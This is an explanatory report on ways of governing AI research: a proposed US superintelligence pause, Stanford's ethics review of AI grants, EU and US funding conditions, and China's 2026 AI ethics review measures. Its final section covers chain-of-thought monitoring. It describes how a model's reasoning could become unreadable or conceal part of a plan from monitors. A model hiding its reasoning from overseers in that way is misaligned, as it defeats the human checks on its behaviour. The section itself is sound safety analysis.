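If the United States stopped alone, laboratories abroad could continue, and some researchers and money might move to them. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. But the pause would start at once, while a treaty could take years. Until then, American companies would have to stop without any assurance that others were stopping.

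The risk of stopping alone depends on whether anyone could control the finished system. A country that built a controllable superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, which is a strong reason not to stop alone. If nobody could control it, being first would bring no benefit. A British lawmaker made this argument for a similar ban in the United Kingdom. In a speech reported by Pinsent Masons, he described an uncontrollable system built on British soil as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". On this view, a country protects itself by refusing to build such a system, whatever its rivals do, although it remains exposed to one built elsewhere.

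Because of that remaining exposure, a domestic ban cannot be enough even if the pessimists are right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research. The two governments would not trust each other, so the plan includes ways for each to verify what the other is doing. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the limits would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it argues that the risks of a race are worse. Governments that believed a hidden project could threaten everyone would need to be able to inspect, whereas the KAIST signatories could accept a university president's word because the worst outcome was one more weapons laboratory.

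## Making funding depend on ethics review

A research funder has less power than a legislature, but in some ways an easier job. Researchers who want its money describe their plans to it, so it does not have to define a dangerous technology or look for people building it in secret. It can then set a funding condition, a requirement that researchers must meet before or while they receive a grant. A project is still easy to change at that point, although reviewers have only a few pages to judge it by. Stanford University has made ethics review a condition of some AI grants since 2020.

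### What human-subjects boards leave out

American universities already have ethics committees for research on people, called institutional review boards. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. A federal regulation, the Common Rule, turned the report's principles into requirements. Researchers cannot collect data from people until a board approves their plan.

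Much AI research never goes before an institutional review board. The Common Rule covers research about human subjects, and a team that trains a model on existing data is usually studying an algorithm rather than people. Stanford's board considers such work outside its remit.

Even when a study has participants, the board must ignore many of its possible consequences. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the grant programme's website, quotes the clause saying that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

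There is a sensible reason for a limit of this kind. A board can estimate the risks to participants and ask for specific protections because the people and the procedure are known. Long-range effects are much more open-ended, since almost any useful finding could do harm in somebody's hands. A board with the power to stop research on those grounds could block a study because its members disliked the policies the results might support. The Stanford team accepts that worrying about overreach is not unreasonable, so it left the boards' role unchanged and created a separate panel that advises a funder.

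In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the panel, gives an example of the gap it was meant to fill. A team developing wearable robotic devices had thought carefully about the risks to the people who would test them. It had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory, and a human-subjects board would not have flagged the omission.

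*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of how people can misuse language technology, found that machine-learning projects typically go to an ethics board only when they involve human subjects or annotators (people who label data), and that boards rarely review the wider effects. A few institutions take a broader view, including Microsoft Research, which has run an ethics programme since 2013 that also considers communities and societies. Oxford University has been reconsidering its rules for AI research, and *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) describes an expert workshop it held on them.

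### Stanford's review, step by step

The Ethics and Society Review works with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards a few large grants and a larger number of small "seed" grants. Applicants begin by writing a statement to accompany the scientific proposal, which is limited to one page for a seed grant, describing the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

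HAI first judges the scientific merit of all the proposals, then sends the panel only those it wants to fund. This saves the panel from reviewing projects that will never start, but it probably also makes rejecting a project harder, because HAI already wants to fund it.

At least two faculty members read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. The panel has included anthropologists, computer scientists, doctors, historians and philosophers. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the ratings, which the researchers never see, to decide which projects the whole panel should discuss.

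Every team receives the written comments. If the panel has little concern, it tells the team that it will recommend the project. Otherwise the team has to reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied. The readers' first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle later correspondence, so that panel members do not damage relations with colleagues. According to Stanford University, the feedback takes one to two weeks.

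The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. The panel may recommend against funding only as a last resort, and HAI kept the right to make the final decision. This is much weaker than the institutional veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose. But the panel can hold up the money while it asks questions, which gives researchers a good reason to answer quickly.

### An AI for keeping students enrolled

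To show what a useful statement would contain, Bernstein and colleagues imagine a project to build an AI that helps students stay in education. The AI would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. If the reward is the number of students who stay, the AI may learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep.

Suppose that an hour of help raises the chance of staying enrolled by six percentage points for a student with few outside pressures, and by two points for a student who also works nights. If an AI has 100 hours to give, one per student, and maximizes the number of students who stay, it would give every hour to the first group and keep six more students. Splitting the hours equally between the two groups would keep only four more. The first plan produces a higher overall retention rate but gives no help to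 the students most likely to drop out.

An applicant who sees this in advance can change the project before anyone trains the AI. In the example, the researchers bring in a collaborator who studies inclusive education, and they plan to test whether the system works for different groups of students, because the overall rate would hide the problem.

The panel met the same problem in a real application for one of the large grants. Six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology wanted to develop AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked how they would keep the system from neglecting students likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. It also asked whose data they would collect and whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers.

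The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. A team member who specialises in education for marginalised communities would lead the work on representation, and the team would test the system with diverse groups. They replied that answering the question about neglected students was one of the aims of the research, and promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted all of this.

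Having a teacher in the room is a design constraint, and an outsider could check whether the researchers kept to it. When asked about the reward, they promised only to work on the problem. That may be all anyone can offer before the research begins, but the panel had to approve the funding without knowing whether the solution would work.

Projects that could help a hostile user are harder to fix in this way. One seed-grant team planned to build models that interpret satellite and similar images for sustainability work. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panel pointed out that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, but passed the project without requiring a reply. Another team wanted to measure stress at work and worried that employers might use this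 to spy on their staff. After several exchanges, it promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published. These explanations might influence other researchers, but they would not restrain an employer who bought a similar device.

The review had more effect on a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, which Stanford HAI (2024) described to the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of basic research. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions than they had proposed. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

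### Results from the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. In the end it supported every project.

That record could mean that the panel approves anything, or that researchers fix their projects when it asks. The comments give some support to the second explanation. Panel members raised ethical issues that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, but offered specific remedies in only six. Several researchers later asked for more guidance on what to do about such issues. One medical researcher wanted help deciding how serious a problem was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

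Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. The reported percentages fit a total of 26 people, so a few projects probably sent more than one answer. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The later journal version, *Ethics and society review* (2021), gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second.

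The intervals account for the small number of answers, but not for possible differences between people who answered and those who did not. If each project counts once, the 58% would fall to about 38% if the review influenced none of the 12 projects with no response, and rise to about 72% if it influenced all of them. The survey did not include the large grants, which the panel had questioned most.

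The willing researchers also varied in enthusiasm. Among researchers whose proposals the panel had approved immediately, 37% would return only if the funder required it. Everyone whose proposal the panel had sent back for changes would return voluntarily, which is more impressive because they had done the most extra work.

The interviews help clarify what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a specific change they had made. One engineering team, which had planned to study wellbeing in buildings, was now considering making privacy its main research question and buildings one application. Another six researchers said it was too early to point to a change but expected one. Five reported no effect on their design. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments on data collection might have changed the project, but even at the funding stage they came too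 late because the data had already been collected.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and there was no control group. Scientists often revise a plan between winning a grant and starting work, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite about the process, although using interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme may have reduced this pressure. Most importantly, researchers who changed their designs cannot know whether the changes prevented any harm.

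HAI could test part of this fairly easily by sending half of the proposals it wants to fund to the review at once and the other half a few months later. Before the second half is reviewed, independent experts could compare the two sets of designs without knowing which had been through the review. This would show whether the review changes projects more than the passage of time does, but it would not measure harm, because the experts would be judging plans.

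### After the money is released

By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in AI research. According to Stanford HAI, the panel was concerned about bias in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. HAI did not include a new survey of how many designs had changed.

Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* both kept the requirement. Each call offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, asked for a one-page ethics statement, and listed the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. This gives ethics some weight in the competition, but it may make applicants less frank, because a team that admits to a serious risk could lose to one that doesn't mention its own. The panel can correct for this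 only if it notices the omission.

The scheme is weaker at checking whether researchers keep their ethics commitments. Under the original plan, HAI would review the commitments as part of each researcher's annual grant report, but a seed grant lasts only one year, so the report arrives when the project is over. The 2026 call lists findings, impact, future plans and publications as contents of that report, and does not mention the ethics commitments.

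The large grants offer a better opportunity. Under Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, a team receives up to $500,000 in the first year and then competes for up to $2 million more over the next two years through a progress report, a public presentation and an interview. HAI could use the interview to ask the tutoring team, for example, how its system treats students who are likely to drop out. By then the team would have a system to test, and most of the money would still be unspent.

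### Review on a larger scale

Magnus considers size the programme's biggest challenge, since reviewing 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40. In the first year, about 15 panel members each read five or six proposals. At that rate, 4,000 proposals would need nearly 1,500 reviewers.

The European Union already reviews thousands of research proposals for ethics issues. *Thorny Roses* notes that every EU-funded project undergoes an ethics review, including those in Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) gives detailed figures for the previous programme. It examines 8,482 proposals that the EU selected for funding between 2016 and 2019 in two of its most competitive schemes.

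Horizon 2020 kept ethics review manageable by sorting proposals. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and in one scheme the funder's staff decided which proposals needed a closer look. Two or more outside experts then screened those proposals, and the most serious cases went on to a fuller assessment. The experts could clear a project or attach requirements to it, and rejections on ethical grounds were very rare.

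The experts attached requirements to 58% of the proposals. In those proposals they identified about 18,300 ethical issues, while the applicants had marked about 8,000 on their own checklists. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes information science. Experts in that group found more than three times as many issues as applicants did. These ratios exaggerate how much applicants overlook overall, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that had no issues or had dealt with them properly. Even so, a funder that relied only on the checklists would have missed many issues.

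Most of the issues concerned research participants, personal data, work outside the EU, or health, safety and the environment. The checklist also covered military use and misuse, but these made up a small share of the issues the experts found. The European procedure reaches many more projects than Stanford's, but in practice it deals mostly with the kinds of risk a traditional ethics board would recognise.

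Of the 35 seed-grant statements at Stanford, ten discussed harm to society and ten discussed misuse, although 14 discussed matters for a human-subjects board. Stanford asks applicants directly about society and gives examples, which probably helped them consider these risks. But applicants to an AI institute that advertises its interest in human welfare may also be unusually ready to do so.

The two European schemes differed in when their requirements fell due. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which pays for researchers' training and mobility, more than 99% of requirements fell due after the funder had signed the grant agreement. For the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists and their teams, 26% did. A requirement that researchers must meet before signing is easier to enforce, because the funder can delay signing until they do. Later requirements can deal with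 problems that only appear once the work has begun, but somebody has to keep checking that researchers meet them.

### What US agencies ask for

Federal agencies in the United States could set similar conditions, but they rarely do. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) opens with a case where such conditions were missing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some officials used the cameras to track tenants with facial recognition and collect evidence for evictions. When members of Congress asked the department to intervene, it replied that the officials had broken no rules. The department later banned automated surveillance in new grants, but agencies can seldom add conditions to grants they have already awarded.

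To find out how common such conditions are, Bateyko and Levy collected funding notices, the documents in which agencies announce a grant and set out its terms. Their sample from the government website Grants.gov had 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched these for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", read the 633 notices that matched, and kept the 407 in which AI was a real part of the programme.

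| How the notice involves AI | Notices |
|---|---|
| Research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| AI suggested as a way to meet other goals | 109 |
| Education and training in AI | 108 |
| An AI tool as a main result of the project | 60 |
| Partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2%, contained conditions or review criteria specific to AI. Some required disclosure. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants to show they knew the principles of safe and responsible AI, and the National Institute of Justice asked for prototypes of tools against human trafficking so that outsiders could audit them. Others restricted the use of AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to make teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for treating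 water pollution.

Few of these conditions resemble Stanford's review. A ban on writing teaching materials with ChatGPT controls how a grantee does the work, but does not require anyone to consider how the results might affect other people. Bateyko and Levy found 25 notices in which agencies did not require this even though it seems important, in areas such as policing, education and healthcare, where AI could affect people's rights. In one, from 2016, the agency sought ways to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. A notice does not give enough detail to establish that a project would be harmful, but these 25 deserve a closer look.

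White House policy helps explain the silence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to compulsory risk management for many government uses of AI, but the budget office exempted grants, even though advocacy groups had asked it to include them. The same order did lead to risk controls on grants in biosecurity, so the government could use funding this way. The Trump administration replaced the AI rules in 2025 and also left grants out.

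The count leaves out the main funders of basic research, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, probably because they publish their notices on their own websites. Many other agencies do not upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov. Bateyko and Levy also excluded general conditions, such as rules on data management, unless the agency connected them to AI. Their finding is strong evidence about the agencies they covered, but not about the two missing funders. Bloomfield, a legal scholar who examined the National Institutes of Health, found that science funders are especially inclined to let the people they fund regulate themselves, which suggests that the missing notices would not reverse the finding.

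Applicants to the National Science Foundation already have to describe how their work could benefit society. The scholars who run Stanford's review have asked the foundation to require them to describe how it could do harm as well. They suggest adding one or two reviewers to the existing panels to assess the answers, which would cost less than setting up a separate review.

### Researchers who do not need the grant

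A funding condition applies only to people who want the money. A Stanford professor who finds another sponsor can do the same research without the panel's approval. Nearly all the researchers interviewed said they wouldn't have time to take part if the process became more demanding. A funder that asks for too much may therefore lose the applicants it most wants to influence.

Ethics conditions on grants mostly don't reach companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. Even if every university had required an ethics review for every grant, the requirement would have applied to at most six of the 95 models.

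The research organisation Epoch AI selects the models on this list by hand for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so the list is incomplete. It also counts only models. Universities still produce datasets, methods and scientific tools that other people use, and the toxicity predictor could have been dangerous without appearing among the notable models. Grant conditions suit this kind of research, but they are a poor way to influence the training of frontier models because companies pay for it themselves.

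Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could do the same by requiring a review before its researchers get something they need, such as permission to hire. Computing time might work better, since a team cannot train a large model without it. But the reviewers would work for the company that hoped to profit from the model, and their managers could overrule them, just as HAI can overrule the Stanford panel. Conferences that ask authors for impact statements reach only the company researchers who publish, and only after the work is finished. A legal duty to submit research for ethics review, such as the one in China, can apply to a company earlier, whether or not it needs outside funding.

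## China's compulsory ethics review of AI research

In China, a company that plans risky AI research must submit it for ethics review even if the company pays for the work itself. The reviewers can refuse permission, whereas Stanford's panel can only advise a funder. The industry ministry and nine other bodies adopted these rules on 20 March 2026 as the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services. The measures took effect that day, two weeks before the ministry announced them on 3 April, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the final text.

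The AI measures adapt a 2023 regulation on ethics review in every field of science, which still applies wherever the AI measures leave something out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English version of the regulation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The ministry published a draft of the AI measures for comment in August 2025, and CSET translated that draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Several changes made after that draft affect how well the review can work.

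### Who has to apply, and when

The measures cover universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies whose AI research or development may create ethical risks. These can be risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The measures apply only to work done in mainland China. As CSET notes, the Chinese term for the area covered leaves out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a company could escape the review by moving a project there or abroad.

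Under the 2023 regulation, researchers first assess their own project's risks, with guidance from an ethics committee, and apply for review if they find that the rules cover it. A team that underestimates the danger may therefore never apply. Applicants for EU grants, for example, often overlooked ethical issues.

The 2026 text sets no date for applying, but the 2023 regulation makes it a violation to carry out research without the required approval, so approval has to come first. Neither text defines when research begins, so it is unclear whether small exploratory experiments need prior approval. The application must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended product and expected users. A team needs to have designed much of the project to provide these details, so in practice the review falls between design and training.

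The team must also submit a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The draft required the assessment to cover "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only the risks of the technology's expected application. This is a loss, because some projects, like the toxicity predictor at Stanford, are dangerous mainly when used by people the researchers never meant to help. A Chinese committee may still ask about misuse, but the final text doesn't explicitly require applicants to raise it.

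The final text refers back to the 2023 regulation, which requires an organisation to have its own ethics committee if it works in AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an English translation, describes the duty as universal.

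Organisations without a suitable committee and researchers without an employer must use a service centre. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set up these centres, which also offer training and advice. Unlike the draft, the final text forbids a centre from carrying out both the first and second reviews of the same project.

### How a committee decides

A committee must have at least seven members, including men and women, people from outside the organisation, and specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a review meeting. A decision to approve or refuse needs the support of two-thirds of those present, so if five attend, four must agree.

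The final text names six areas for reviewers to examine.

| Area | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the work have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable given its benefits? |
| Fairness | Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and do they guard against discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithms? |
| Control and reliability | Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference, can users step in, and is there a plan for emergencies? |
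| Transparency | Does the team disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks, and can it explain how the system behaves? |
| Accountability | Do records cover the data, algorithm and model at every step, and are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Does the team protect private data when it collects, stores and uses them? |

The draft did not treat privacy as a separate area, and it put human well-being last, in a general item about staff and risk plans. The changes to both make the list more complete. But none of the six areas has a threshold for passing, so two committees could apply the same question about fairness and reach opposite results.

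The committee can approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and then review it again. It must give reasons for a refusal and suggest changes when it wants a revision. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

The time limit depends on the route.

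| Route | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days after the committee accepts the application |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up of a project that has changed little | At least two members | 30 days |
| Expert re-review | Research on a national list | The committee first, then a panel that a ministry or province organises | A further 30 days for the panel |
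| Emergency | Public emergencies | Members or advisers with relevant expertise | 72 hours in all, with 36 hours for the committee's part if experts must also review the project |

The committee can extend the 30 days in complicated cases if it sets a new date. A missed deadline does not count as permission, although it would under the university veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose. The simplified route sensibly lets the two reviewers approve a project by themselves but not block it. If they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse the project, it goes to a full meeting. The 2023 regulation forbids anyone to lower the standards of review in an emergency.

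After approving a project, the committee must review it again at least every 12 months in most cases, or every six months for research on the national list, and it can suspend or end the work. At the pace of progress METR has measured, the committee could miss a great deal between reviews. The measures partly deal with this by requiring the project's leader to report any change in risk promptly, but the leader has to notice the change and be willing to report it.

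### The second review by outside experts

Three kinds of research need a second review after the committee has passed them:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

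All three come almost word for word from the 2023 regulation, where they are the last of seven items. The other four are creating new species, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genes of human embryos, and clinical studies of brain implants. The officials who wrote the AI measures added no items of their own, so their list does not mention models that can break into computers, help make biological weapons or automate AI research. The industry and science ministries can update the list without rewriting the measures, which is useful because the main dangers in this field were hard to name in 2023.

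State-owned companies under the central government, and universities and institutes directly under national bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. Everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. The panel must have at least five leading specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Panel members may not review a decision by their own committee and must declare any direct interest. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on its opinion.

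The panel judges the committee's work more than the project. It asks whether the committee followed the law in the first review and properly assessed the risks and safeguards. Under the 2023 regulation, the panel must also consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development". A panel could read this as advice to be realistic about what Chinese laboratories can do, or as a reason to accept more risk in a field where China wants to catch up.

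The committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. Carrying out listed research without passing both reviews is a violation, so the panel in effect has a veto. The panel's review is a stronger check than Stanford's because the experts do not work for the applicant and nobody has yet promised to fund the project.

A large exception lets a project skip the expert review if it already falls under China's registration, filing or approval rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI services, and those rules include ethical requirements. The ministry's explanation, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exception could also exempt many of the models best able to influence public opinion, since the other rules cover chatbots and recommendation systems. The company's own committee would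 still review such a project. But if the company files only when it is ready to launch the service, the first outside check comes after training, when changes cost much more.

### A control system for a chemical plant

Suppose a private company wants to develop an AI that controls the temperature and pressure of reactors in a chemical plant. The AI could open valves or shut down a reactor without waiting for an operator. The project would need both reviews because the system would be highly autonomous and operate in a dangerous setting.

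The company's committee accepts the application on 1 June. The plan gives operators a stop button, which seems to satisfy the requirement that users can step in. But one member points out that the AI acts within two seconds, while an operator needs about 30 seconds to understand an alarm, so the button could stop the AI's next action but would rarely prevent the first mistake.

On 25 June the committee asks for a revision that requires an operator to confirm any action the plant cannot safely reverse, except an emergency shutdown. It also asks for simulator tests in which two sensors fail together. The company submits a new plan on 10 July, and the committee approves it on 30 July.

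The company applies to the provincial authorities on 3 August, and they have until 2 September to reply. Their panel checks whether the committee was right to exempt emergency shutdowns, because stopping some reactors suddenly can cause an accident. If the panel is satisfied, the committee can give final approval in early September, three months after it accepted the application. The company then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, where officials can see the plan and the results of both reviews.

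The first follow-up is due by early March. In December, the company decides to cut the night shift from three operators to one. The AI is unchanged, but fewer people can now correct it. The project's leader should report this at once, and if the risk has changed greatly, the company needs a new committee decision and another expert review. If the leader doesn't report it, the committee may not learn of the change until March.

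The early review was useful in this case because the company could still change how much freedom to give the AI. Neither the committee nor the panel could know in June how the trained system would behave, so the simulator tests matter as much as the original approval.

### Companies reviewing themselves

The Chinese measures cover companies that are not bound by grant conditions. They can require a company to undergo review before it spends heavily on training, and a refusal is binding regardless of who funds the work.

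For most research, the company's own committee makes the decision. The measures require organisations to give committees staff, offices and money, and to protect their independence, but do not specify how. A member who works for the company may have to refuse a project that the chief executive wants, and the rules do not specifically protect that member from losing a job or promotion. Outside members help keep a committee independent, but the 2023 regulation sets no minimum share for them.

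Service centres are more independent of the company but may have a different conflict of interest. The local authorities that supervise a centre may also want AI businesses to grow in their region. If companies can choose among several centres, a strict one could lose work to a lenient one.

Skill is another problem. The medical ethicist Liu Junrong says in 张 (2026, *AI与伦理*) that review committees vary widely in ability between institutions, and that members need technical knowledge as well as ethical awareness. Liu was discussing medicine, where such committees have existed for longer. Companies that set up their first AI committee in 2026 will probably find it at least as hard to recruit qualified members.

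Weak committees matter more because organisations working together may recognise one another's reviews. This avoids duplicate reviews, but they could also rely on whichever committee is least strict.

Penalties are uncertain too. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the measures have no penalty scheme of their own, so officials must use existing laws. The draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress, while the final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These additions give officials more options when a project mishandles data. They may be less useful against a company that handles its data lawfully but skips the ethics review.

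The 2023 regulation lists the offences more clearly, including forging documents, starting without approval, going beyond the approved plan and interfering with a review. Serious cases can lead to civil or criminal liability under other laws. Yet the organisation has the main duty to investigate violations, and a higher authority takes over only when the organisation or its leaders are suspected. Officials may therefore depend on a complaint from inside the organisation to learn that a review never took place.

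### Public order and public opinion

The review also serves political aims. CSET summarises the draft's purpose as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The six areas that committees examine are not worded that way. The political element comes mainly from the words "public order" in the scope of the measures and from the national list, which specifically includes research that could mobilise public opinion.

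There are good reasons to worry about such research in any country, since a system that can change the views of millions of people could help a fraudster or a foreign government. But the wording applies whether or not the influence is deceptive and whether or not people have agreed to it, so it covers a tool that helps citizens organise a campaign as well as one that spreads false rumours. Under the list, a panel organised by the authorities could refuse the campaign tool and approve a system for official propaganda.

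This is the same risk of capture that the proposal for university vetoes faced, but it is more serious here because the government appoints the experts who make the second decision. It affects some parts of the scheme more than others. The questions about faulty sensors and human control in the chemical plant would make sense under any government. Another country could adopt the early review of company research without the category for public opinion, or limit that category to deception and require panels to publish their reasons.

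### The first eight months

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public figures on how many AI projects Chinese committees had reviewed, refused or stopped under the new measures, and no public case of a penalty. Most of the available evidence concerns preparation. 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) reports that Soul App, a social media company with many young users, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, which is a much easier step than turning down one of its own products.

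The ministry began a trial of the system soon after publishing it. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the trial would start in provinces and cities that already host national zones for AI innovation. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the trial ran from 1 June to 30 November in one or two cities per province. Provincial authorities had to hold at least three expert reviews, and the ministry planned to check progress every month. The plan also called for more than five technical standards and a database of risky cases. In late August, the ministry said the work was under way in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*).

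Successful regions can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards should encourage them to build committees and finish reviews, but could also discourage them from reporting that a committee approved something dangerous. The cities must give the ministry a final report, but none seems to have been published in the first days after the trial ended.

Officials have meanwhile begun to make the general questions more specific. *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026) describes guidance on AI for medical imaging that a branch of the national ethics commission published in August. Under this guidance, researchers should test whether an algorithm gives consistent results across machines, hospitals and patient groups, and make sure that nobody can identify a patient from the processed data. A committee can check these points far more easily than it can decide whether a design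 is "reasonable". Guidance on developing intelligent robots followed on 1 December, according to 新华网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026).

Such detail is still scarce. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in late November that technology ethics lacks action rather than agreement, because few concrete measures back its principles and technology changes faster than the rules. Jiang was speaking at the first annual meeting of a new national society for technology ethics (刘, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

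If the ministry publishes results from the trial, the number of refusals will be a poor measure of success, because reviewers can demand many changes while refusing almost nothing, as they do in Europe. Readers would learn more from how many projects the Chinese committees sent back, what the researchers changed, and how often the expert panels disagreed with a company's own committee.

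## The appeal to keep AI reasoning readable

A Chinese ethics committee has to ask whether a team can explain how its system behaves. Many current language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. This text, known as a chain of thought, is some of the best evidence of how they behave, and a person or another AI can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Future models may not work this way. In July 2025, researchers from competing companies asked developers to keep this text readable while models still depended on it. They were trying to influence how companies design and train models, without a law or grant money behind them.

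### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as tokens, each a word or part of one. To produce a token, the model passes information through a fixed stack of layers. Information cannot go back from a later layer to an earlier one during that pass, which limits how many steps the model can perform in a row. Once the model has written a token, it can read that token back in at the first layer and continue from there, so the text acts as its working memory.

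For example, suppose a model has 100 layers and can perform at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes something. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform up to 100,000 steps, but any chain longer than 100 steps has to pass through the text. If the designers instead send each token through the same layers 50 times, a technique called recurrent depth, the model can perform 5,000 steps between one token and the next. A calculation of that length need not appear in the text. Designs for "latent reasoning" go further and replace written steps with lists of numbers that people cannot read directly.

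Even an ordinary transformer may not write out all of its reasoning. It has to write some of it down when a task is too long for a single pass, but on easier tasks it does so without needing to, and further training could remove that tendency. It could also write down the harmless part of a plan and leave out the rest.

### What the 2025 paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others came from Meta, Amazon, universities, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Four other experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They all spoke for themselves, so no company had promised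 anything. No author listed a Chinese developer as an employer, although two of the paper's examples of reasoning models are from China.

They thought the opportunity was fragile because developers could lose it through ordinary attempts to improve a model.

| Change | Why a developer might make it | How it could affect the text |
|---|---|---|
| Much more reinforcement learning on final answers | Better results on hard tasks | The text may drift away from ordinary language, because only the answer earns a reward |
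| Rewards for the reasoning itself | Shorter, tidier or safer reasoning | The text may look better but reveal less about how the model reaches its answer |
| Rewards for answers that people like | A more pleasant product | The reasoning may change too, because the same weights produce both |
| New architectures | Greater ability or lower cost | The model may need to write down less, or nothing |

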